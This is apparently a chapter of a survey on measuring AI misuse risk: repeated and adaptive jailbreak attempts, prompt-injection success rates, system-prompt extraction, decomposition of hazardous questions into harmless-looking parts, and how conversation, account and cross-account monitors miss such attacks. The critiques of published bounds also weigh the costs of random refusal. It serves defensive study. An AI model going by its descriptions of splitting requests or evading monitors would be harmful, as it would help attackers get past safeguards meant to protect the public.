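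The EDPB accepted comments on the draft guidelines until 30 October 2026 and has not yet published a final version. The underlying law may also change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on a package of amendments on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, which will probably settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

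## Asking a model again after it refuses

A model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time may still comply on a later attempt. How fast the risk grows depends on whether the person asking learns from the earlier refusals.

In *fresh* tries, the person ignores the model's earlier answers and either repeats the request in separate conversations or rewords it, so every try is a new draw. In *informed* tries, the person uses each answer to choose the next question. The retry formula describes fresh tries at one request with a fixed chance of success, but not informed tries, because their chance of success can rise as the person learns.

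### Why an average failure rate misleads

Suppose a developer puts many dangerous requests to a model once each, and the model complies with 0.1% of them. The retry formula suggests that 63% of the requests would succeed within 1,000 tries, but this is right only if every request has the same 0.1% chance. The average would also be 0.1% if 90% of the requests never succeeded and the other 10% succeeded 1% of the time:

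| Tries at each request | Requests that succeed if all have a 0.1% chance | Requests that succeed if 10% have a 1% chance and the rest have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.96% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 10% |

A test with ten tries per request could barely distinguish these models. By 1,000 tries, almost all the vulnerable requests have succeeded, so further tries add little.

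For a given average, unequal chances always produce a lower total than equal ones. But this doesn't help the developer much, because someone who repeats one of the vulnerable requests is almost certain to get an answer within 1,000 tries.

### Published success rates by number of attempts

Anthropic's system cards, its published reports on each model's abilities and safety, include some attack success rates by number of attempts. The attacks are prompt injections in material the model reads, such as web pages. The rates show how success grows with repetition, but they don't measure how often a model complies when a user repeats a refused request.

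The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for "very strong" attacks from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports results from the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, including attacks on the model while it used a graphical interface. The last column applies the retry formula to the success rate for one attempt:

| Test | Attempts | Measured success | Retry formula |
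|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% | |
| | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | |
| | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

The formula is nearly right for ten attempts but badly wrong for 100 or more. Different chances of success across scenarios would explain this, with the model complying after a few attempts in some and hardly ever in others. The formula would also give too high a figure if later attempts were too similar to earlier ones to count as independent.

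The setting mattered more than the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded. In the graphical interface, added safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Later models did better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks in another Gray Swan test succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. None succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

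These are good results, but we can't infer much about longer attacks from one point on the curve. If every attempt had the same chance of success in every scenario, the 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts would grow to about 74% after 1,000, but if attacks always succeeded in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, it would stay at 2.0%. And if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample, up to 2.3% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence.

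### How mixtures produce power laws

Success rates over many requests often follow a *power law*. Once most requests have succeeded, each tenfold increase in tries divides the share that has not yet succeeded by roughly the same number. This is surprising because a single request with success probability p fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law.

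Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true. After k tries, the requests the model has refused every time are mostly those with less than about a 1/k chance of being answered on any one try. If the share of requests with a chance below x is proportional to x^b when x is small, then the share still unanswered after k tries is roughly proportional to k^−b.

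In the simplest example, the chance p that the model complies on any one try is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests. Averaging (1 − p)^k over all values of p gives 1/(k + 1), the share of requests still refused after k tries. That share is 10% after 9 tries, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. If every request had the average chance of 50% instead, only 0.2% would still be refused after 9 tries and practically none after 99.

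Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a power law appears only when the very small chances of success on a single try follow a pattern like this. They checked the explanation against earlier data on 159 harmful requests put to several leading models. For each request, the chance of continued failure fell exponentially with the number of tries, while the average over all requests usually followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request to it succeeded within the allowed number of tries, so there was no group of very resistant requests to slow the average's decline.

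### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

Applying the retry formula to each request separately avoids the mistake of using one average, but the forecast for 1,000 tries still tends to be too low if each request's chance of success is estimated from 100 tries. A request with a true chance of 0.5% per try has a 61% probability of failing all 100, and its forecast would then be zero. Over 1,000 tries, the probability that it succeeds at least once is more than 99%.

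Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead fit a curve to the chances of all the requests together. They use a *beta distribution*, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For large N this gives a power law with exponent α, so a tester who has made n tries per request can use

share holding out after N tries = share holding out after n tries × (n/N)^α.

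For example, if half the requests hold out after 100 tries and α is 0.5, about 16% will hold out after 1,000.

The test of the method used the same 159 requests, three automated attacks, two models and two automated graders. From 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case where the true rate was 92.6%, the new method predicted 89.4% and the obvious one 77.2%.

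Feng and colleagues also estimate how many tries an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In one test they predicted that 95% of requests would succeed within 466 tries, and the true number was 484. But by their formula, a small α makes risk grow slowly, not quickly as they write. Reducing the share of requests that have not yet succeeded from 20% to 5% takes four times as many tries when α is 1, and sixteen times as many when α is 0.5.

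A ranking of attacks based on single tries can also be wrong. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first try but more successful by the fifteenth.

The choice of grader can matter more than the forecasting error. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate after 1,000 tries was 97.6% with one grader and 88.0% with the other. More tries also give the grader more chances to mark a harmless answer as harmful.

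Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, use a similar curve but concentrate the tries on the requests with the fewest successes so far, since the hardest requests determine what happens after many tries. When compared with 10,000 stored tries per problem, their forecasts were closer than those of two older methods, one of which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

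All these forecasts are less reliable when some requests can never succeed. A beta distribution allows for extremely small chances of success but not for a group of requests with no chance, so it predicts that every request will eventually succeed. In the example where 90% of requests are invulnerable, the success rate levels off at 10%. Testing can't distinguish no chance from a very small one, because a request that fails 10,000 times could still have a 3 in 10,000 chance of succeeding on each try. A forecast for 1,000 tries is therefore much more reliable than one for a billion.

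### Forecasting the riskiest request

After release, users also send far more *different* requests than testers have tried, and some may be much riskier than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts how risky the worst of these requests will be.

Researchers first measure each test query's chance of producing the harmful output, however small, and then examine how the highest chance grows with the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a chance of 1 in 9 million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 3,000. The natural logarithms of these chances are about −16 and −8. If each tenfold increase in queries keeps halving the logarithm, it will be −4 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, which is a chance of 1.8%. For 100,000 queries it will be −2, or 13.5%. The actual method fits a line to the ten riskiest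 test queries.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true chance. Across all their settings, which included tests with only 100 queries, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

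Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one exact harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but misses other wordings. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and searched for a telltale keyword, the forecasts were usually within a factor of two. Jones and colleagues also found that the combined risk from many queries can be high even when no single query is especially risky.

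The forecasts assume that users' queries resemble the test queries, so they don't cover people who adapt to the model's answers. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and a service with a billion queries a day would need a much larger extrapolation.

### Measuring one very small chance

A developer with access to the model can estimate a tiny chance of failure on a single prompt without waiting for the failure to occur. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses *importance sampling*, which draws answers from an altered model that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and is 100,000 times as likely to give it as the original. In 1,000 samples, it produces about 100 harmful answers. Each counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, so the total is about 0.001 failures in 1,000 samples,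 which gives an estimate of one in a million for the original.

The estimate can become very unstable if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of failure that the original can produce. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure.

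Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the changes that safety training made to a model's token probabilities to push the model in a direction that makes failures common enough to measure. They then extrapolate back to its normal failure rate. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 graded outputs, the method could estimate failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of outputs to measure directly.

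### When each answer guides the next question

Informed tries require a different measure. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, estimate how many bits of useful information an attacker gets from each answer. They studied three kinds of attack on language models:

- recovering a *system prompt*, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts;
- getting a harmful answer to a request the model should refuse; and
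- recovering articles that the model was supposed to have unlearned.

The tests covered seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 4 families, with up to 2,000 queries per attack. For hidden prompts and unlearned articles, an attack counted as successful if the recovered text had a similarity score of at least 0.8 with the original. For refused requests, an automated classifier classified answers as harmful or harmless.

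The number of queries needed depended heavily on what the attacker could see:

| What the attacker sees | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| Answers only | About 1,000 |
| Answers and token probabilities | About 100 |
| Answers and the model's reasoning | A few dozen |

For attackers who adapted to earlier answers, doubling the estimated leakage roughly halved the number of queries they needed. Attackers who only paraphrased their request needed far more queries, and that number depended little on the leakage because they didn't use the leaked information.

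### Testing the bits-per-query bound

Kaneko and Baldwin also claim a general minimum for the number of queries. If each answer leaks at most I bits, they say that an attacker who accepts an error rate of ε needs at least

log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. This can't be right. Suppose the secret is yes or no with equal probability, and the model states it truthfully. The answer leaks one bit and the attacker knows the secret after one query. For an error rate of 0.1%, the formula requires ten.

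The bound can also fail for noisy answers. If each answer is independently correct 90% of the time, each one leaks about 0.53 bits. The formula then requires 13 queries for a 1% error rate, but taking the majority of five answers gives an error rate of only 0.9%.

The mistake is in the last part of the proof, which starts from *Fano's inequality*. The inequality implies that an attacker who can reliably name a secret must have received most of the information in it. The number of bits needed therefore depends mainly on the secret's length and is never more than one for a one-bit secret. But the proof concludes that the attacker needs log₂(1/ε) bits for a secret of any length.

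Their paper also gives a version for long secrets that does follow from Fano's inequality. If the secret is equally likely to be any of K possibilities, the attacker needs at least

((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

queries. For a random 128-bit key in a hidden prompt, log₂ K is 128. If each answer leaks at most 0.5 bits, a 1% error rate requires at least (0.99 × 128 − 1) / 0.5 = 251.4 queries, so 252. As with any limit on leakage, the 0.5 bits has to take account of the earlier answers. An ordinary hidden prompt also contains less information than random text of the same length, because an attacker can guess much of its wording.

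Even the correct bound is of little use for assessing attackers who accept a smaller chance of success, because average leakage can be low even if an answer occasionally reveals everything. If each answer reveals the whole key with probability 1/256 and otherwise reveals nothing, the average is still 0.5 bits, but the attacker has a 50% chance of getting the key after about 177 queries.

The theory also fits refused requests poorly. A system prompt is fixed before the attacker's first question, so each answer can add to what the attacker knows about it. For refused requests, Kaneko and Baldwin treat the attack's success or failure as the secret, and this can change from one query to the next. The measured relationship between leakage and the number of queries may still be a useful rule of thumb there, but Fano's inequality doesn't explain it.

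### Limits on attempts, fixed outputs and hidden reasoning

Limits on attempts work against both kinds of tries. In the example where 10% of requests are vulnerable, a limit of ten tries keeps the share that succeed just below 1%, compared with 10% after 1,000 tries. In the Gray Swan results for Opus 4.5, stopping an attacker after ten attempts instead of 100 would have cut the success rate from 63% to 33.6%. As with memorised text, the limit has to cover all of an attacker's accounts. It also has to count rewordings. It doesn't stop requests that succeed on the first try.

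For long secrets, Fano's inequality converts a limit on leaked bits into a maximum chance of success. After 100 answers that leak at most 0.5 bits each, an attacker has at most a (50 + 1)/128 chance, or about 40%, of identifying the 128-bit key. The bound can't show that the risk is very small, because it gives 0.8% even with no queries.

If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating a refused prompt won't change the answer, but rewording it might. Feng and colleagues also note that real services don't always give the same output for the same prompt, so an operator may have to store answers and reuse them.

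The effect of reducing randomness on informed tries is less clear. Kaneko and Baldwin found that less random outputs leaked less information and increased the number of queries needed. In principle, though, removing randomness can help the attacker. A model that gives the correct yes-or-no answer 90% of the time would give it every time if it always chose its most likely answer.

Hiding the model's reasoning and token probabilities slows informed attacks. In Kaneko and Baldwin's tests, it increased the typical number of queries from a few dozen to about 1,000, so a limit of 100 queries would stop many attackers who see only answers but few who can also read the reasoning. It also prevents honest users from checking how the model reached its answer. Hiding the reasoning does nothing against fresh tries, since an attacker waiting for one compliant answer doesn't need to learn from the refusals.

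## Hazardous knowledge gathered from harmless-looking questions

If a model refuses a request, the user can split it into several questions that the model will answer, and then combine the answers. Researchers call this *decomposition*. Suppose a chatbot refuses to name the murderer in a detective novel but will say whether a character has an alibi. If the only suspects are the butler, the cook and the gardener, anyone who learns that the butler and the cook both have alibis can tell that the gardener did it.

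Neither answer names the murderer, so a filter that checks each answer separately has no reason to block either. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, compare such filters with early attempts to anonymise tables one at a time, and cite Ganta and colleagues' work among the reasons those attempts failed. They argue that a model that never gives a forbidden answer can still be unsafe, because people can often work out dangerous knowledge from facts that also have ordinary uses.

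### Measuring what the attacker has learned

Counting forbidden answers would miss this kind of attack, so Glukhov and colleagues measure how much more confident the attacker becomes in the correct answer. If the attacker gives it a probability of p before the attack and p′ afterwards, the *impermissible information leakage* is

p′ × log(p′/p).

The logarithm measures the growth in confidence, and multiplying by p′ gives more weight to attackers who end up fairly sure. A rise in confidence from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first counts as 100 times as much leakage.

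They tested decomposition on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. They kept 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a safety filter flagged as unsafe. Small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters attacked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had filters on both questions and answers. Each attack used about six interactions. For comparison, they ran PAIR, a standard automated jailbreak that tries to get the forbidden answer directly.

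| Attacking model | Subject | Leakage from decomposition | Leakage from the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Llama 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

If the logarithms are natural, a leakage of 0.95 means that an attacker who started with a blind guess among four options (25% confidence) ended at about 81%, and a leakage of 0.43 means about 55%. Decomposition did better in every row, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance.

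These results come from small, now outdated models, and the questions were a poor test of refusals. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing. Someone could have asked those models directly, so there was no reason to split the question, and splitting it made the answers worse.

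### Results on stronger models

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore wrote harder questions. From thousands of candidates, they kept 50 biology questions that weak models usually got wrong, safety-trained models refused to answer, and several strong models answered the same way. They checked the answers only by whether models agreed, so some of the answers they treated as correct may be wrong.

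A weak model without safety training split each question, put the parts to a stronger model and combined the replies. The table shows how often it chose the correct option, with the best of four jailbreaks for comparison:

| Stronger model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
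| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

The low scores in the second column mostly reflect refusals, so they are a poor baseline. Blind guessing would score about 25%, and an attacker who knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 50%. The gain against GPT-5 is therefore real but smaller than it looks when measured from 1.3%.

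Decomposition didn't always beat the best jailbreak. Its advantage was largest against GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best but still answered 48.3% of the partial questions. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably seems to protect less against decomposition than against jailbreaks.

Newer models have the same weakness when they act as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built 253 harmful tasks, such as data theft and financial crime, and had a model divide each into an average of six parts. Three safety filters, given the parts separately, rated about 97% of them harmless. Across seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refusals fell when the tasks were divided, and the agents completed more of them. The tasks took place in simulated company systems, so the results provide little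 evidence about biology or chemistry.

### Limiting the total leakage

Glukhov and colleagues also propose a guarantee against decomposition, which they call *information censorship*. It requires the system to keep the expected leakage from any one interaction below a limit ε, whatever the attacker asks. This ε limits leakage about a forbidden answer, unlike the epsilon of differential privacy.

Their composition theorem states that the total leakage from k interactions is at most

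kε + a term for dependence between the answers.

The second term measures how much each answer depends on the earlier ones once the secret is fixed. It is large for the coin toss and the answer about whether the toss matches the secret, because anyone who knows the secret can predict one from the other. If the secret determines every answer, the term is zero and the limits add up.

However, the theorem is wrong for the measure it uses, as the detective novel shows. Suppose a reader thinks the three suspects are equally likely, and the gardener did it. Clearing the butler raises the reader's confidence in the gardener from a third to a half, a leakage of 0.29 bits. Clearing the cook instead would leak the same amount. But clearing both makes the reader certain and leaks 1.58 bits, far more than the 0.58 bits the two separate leaks add up to. The theorem concerns averages over what the reader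 thinks possible, but these exceed its limit too. Each answer leaks 0.195 bits on average, so the two together should leak at most 0.39 bits, but they leak 0.53. The dependence term is zero, because the murderer's identity determines both answers.

The error is in the last step of the proof, which is valid only if the sum includes every possible conclusion, whereas the leakage measure counts only the forbidden one. The bound does hold for ordinary *mutual information*, which counts everything the answers reveal about all the suspects. A system could limit mutual information instead, because it is never smaller than the expected leakage, but the system would then also have to restrict harmless learning.

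Even the corrected theorem covers only questions that the attacker chooses in advance. In the tests, the attacking model chose its second set of three questions after seeing the answers to the first set.

### What random refusals cost honest users

Glukhov and colleagues propose meeting such a limit by refusing at random. The system gives its normal answer with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty reply. Unlike the auditor's refusal to give the largest bonus, a random refusal reveals nothing about the answer.

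Suppose one answer can leak at most 1 bit, and the developer wants to limit the total leak over ten interactions to 0.5 bits. If the limits for each interaction sum to the total limit, each interaction may leak 0.05 bits on average, so the system can answer only 5% of the time.

With random refusal, an honest user who asks one question has a 95% chance of getting nothing, and even ten attempts give only about a 40% chance of at least one answer. An attacker who needs just that answer has the same 40% chance, which is high for a system that is supposed to be safe. Random refusal works much better against someone who needs several answers. If an attack requires five different answers and the attacker tries each question twice, the chance of getting all five is about 1 in 110,000.

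The system could refuse at random only on sensitive subjects, which would spare most users. The refusals would still affect people such as vaccine researchers and security engineers, who have good reasons to ask about those subjects. Glukhov and colleagues prove a more general trade-off for any system that meets their limit. If an honest user wants the same knowledge as an attacker, the system can't provide it to only one of them.

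### How hazardous knowledge differs from a diagnosis

The comparison with k-anonymity works well for the filters. But Alice's diagnosis is one fact about one person, and each hospital knows whose records it holds and which column is sensitive. Nobody has a comparable list of hazardous knowledge. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that developers can't know every harmful aim in advance, so any written safety policy will be incomplete.

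The leakage also depends on what the asker already knows. Suppose an answer leaves two people 90% sure of a dangerous fact. The leakage is 2.85 bits for the person who started at 10% and 0.15 bits for the person who started at 80%. To guarantee a limit on leakage, a developer has to consider every level of knowledge an attacker might have, including that of an expert who lacks only one ordinary-looking detail.

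Background knowledge matters in Alice's case too, because her employer knew which hospitals she had visited. Differential privacy solves that problem with a bound that holds whatever an outsider knows, but it can't protect hazardous knowledge in the same way. It hides individual records, and hazardous knowledge in biology or chemistry is more like the link between smoking and lung disease, a general fact that usually appears in many records.

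Another difference is that an attacker may be able to get the knowledge elsewhere. Evaluators therefore measure *uplift*, which is how much a model helps compared with an alternative, but they choose different alternatives. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 527 teams of non-experts that compares access to a pre-release model with access to the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares Reflection's model Beam with Kimi K3, a model people can already download. Comparing a new model with an available one is a sensible way to judge the effect of one release. But if every developer uses the latest available model, each increase may look small while the total becomes large.

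The comparison with k-anonymity works better when the secret is a private fact. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies groups of AI agents that each hold different data about people. As with the two hospitals, the agents' combined answers reveal a sensitive fact that no single answer does. In one defence, each agent considers what the asker might be trying to find out. This reduced leakage but made the agents noticeably less helpful to honest users. A second defence, in which the agents consult each other before answering, balanced privacy and helpfulness better. Like the hospitals' joint table, it requires the data holders to cooperate.

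### Knowing a fact and being able to use it

Alice's employer needs no special skill to use her diagnosis against her, but someone who has gathered the facts about a dangerous biological procedure still has to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps novices with such laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus. Half had internet access only, and the other half also had leading AI models from mid-2025.

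Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The developers' safety classifiers were off, so participants had little need to disguise or split their questions. Even so, the answers did not enable most of them to finish the tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect of AI. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

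On-screen tasks give a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and computer tasks. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. A large leakage score on a multiple-choice test is closer to success on these tasks than to success in a laboratory.

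The laboratory results also come from models well over a year old. The same review cites evidence that newer models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus. Reflection's more recent trial had only 20 participants, who wrote plans without testing them, so it can't settle how much this matters. The company says its own laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

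Practical skill is less of a barrier to cyberattacks, where the model's answer may be a working program and an agent can run it.

### Monitoring a whole conversation

If the danger lies in the combination of answers, an obvious defence is to have a monitor examine the answers together. This is the same idea as auditing a database's query history, except that the monitor has to judge the asker's purpose instead of checking whether the released numbers determine a secret.

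Monitors can detect a harmful task quite well when it is split up within one conversation. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups on conversations between users and agents. Their preferred type, which judges the agent's actions, ranked a conversation containing a split-up harmful task as more suspicious than a harmless one about 95% of the time.

But all the monitors were poor at identifying when the harm began. An alarm raised after the last answer is too late to stop the user from learning the information, and one raised too early interrupts someone who may have done nothing wrong. A high score for sorting finished conversations therefore overstates how much harm a monitor would prevent.

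Monitoring can reduce some mistakes and cause others. *TwinGate* (2026) cites findings that filters with no memory of earlier requests miss dangerous combinations and also wrongly flag complicated but legitimate requests. The earlier conversation may show that an alarming question is part of ordinary work.

### Monitoring an account

People can also spread their questions over many conversations. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested a monitor that stores the most suspicious questions from each account. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, the chance of ranking a harmful user above a harmless one rose from 71% when the monitor judged questions separately to 86% when it judged them together. With a smaller model that they trained on examples of the attack, that chance rose only from 76% to 79%. False alarms increased sharply when only a small share of a user's questions related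 to the harmful task.

This kind of monitoring reduces users' privacy, because the provider has to keep records of what people ask and let a model, or sometimes an employee, search them for signs of bad intent. Patients, journalists and researchers may have good reasons to ask sensitive questions that look worse when read together. Keeping the records longer would catch slower attacks but also leave the provider with more private information to protect.

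### Monitoring across accounts

Monitoring each account separately doesn't help if one person uses several. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive. If a group looks suspicious enough, a language model examines the requests together. Anthropic Insights also groups similar conversations, but it does so to hide individual users rather than find them.

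The researchers tested it on cyberattacks that they had divided among many accounts and mixed with harmless traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
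| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Looking across accounts helped in both cases, but the monitor still missed about a third of the attacks in the larger test. Its false alarm rate of 1.47% is also high for a popular service. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, the monitor would wrongly block 14,700. Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, so nearly all the alarms would be false.

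A more basic limit arises when the questions come from different accounts. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a dangerous task. They may belong to three strangers with ordinary reasons for asking, or to one person who will combine the answers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that no monitor can tell these cases apart if everything the provider can see is the same in both. Understanding the questions better doesn't help, because it doesn't reveal who will receive the answers.

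A monitor can still do well if honest people ask for those parts from established accounts and attackers use new ones, because it can treat new accounts more strictly. But Sun and colleagues show that this advantage disappears when attackers can keep trying and learn from what the provider blocks. For any fixed low rate of false alarms, the attackers' chance of success approaches 100% as the number of tries grows.

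They also tested ten monitoring policies on 91 computer tasks, using 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. No policy reliably stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. On types of task that were new to the policies, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt. A provider willing to block more honest users could stop more attacks, and the result might differ for subjects where few honest people ask for the same pieces.

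The assumption that attackers can use many unconnected accounts is realistic for organised groups, as shown by the networks of fraudulent accounts used to copy Claude's abilities. Opening and paying for dozens of accounts may be an obstacle for an individual. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that providers could make this harder by checking identities or payment details more strictly. Stricter checks would make account-level monitoring more effective, but honest users would lose their anonymity, and a provider still wouldn't know what somebody had learned from another company's model.

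### Removing the knowledge during training

A developer can avoid much of this surveillance by trying to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. If the model lacks the knowledge, it doesn't matter how many accounts an attacker has or how cleverly they divide the question. This approach is especially attractive for models that people can download, because the developer can't monitor how they are used.

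The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to preserve general programming skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

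The filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the ability in place. The previous model scored only 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so the gain between versions was about five times the loss from filtering.

One possible reason is that Moonshot started filtering too late. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the new model as built on the same base as Kimi K3 and different mainly in its later training. If so, the filtering couldn't have removed what the base model had already learned. Another possible reason is that finding weaknesses in software depends heavily on understanding software. A model that has read no hacking guides may be able to work out much of their content from ordinary programming knowledge, which is decomposition inside the model.

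Removal may work better for knowledge that is harder to infer, such as a specific experimental result. But users can still supply missing documents in a prompt, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further. Removal also makes the model less useful to honest users. Moonshot argues that open models can improve security by letting more organisations check their own software, but finding a weakness to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.
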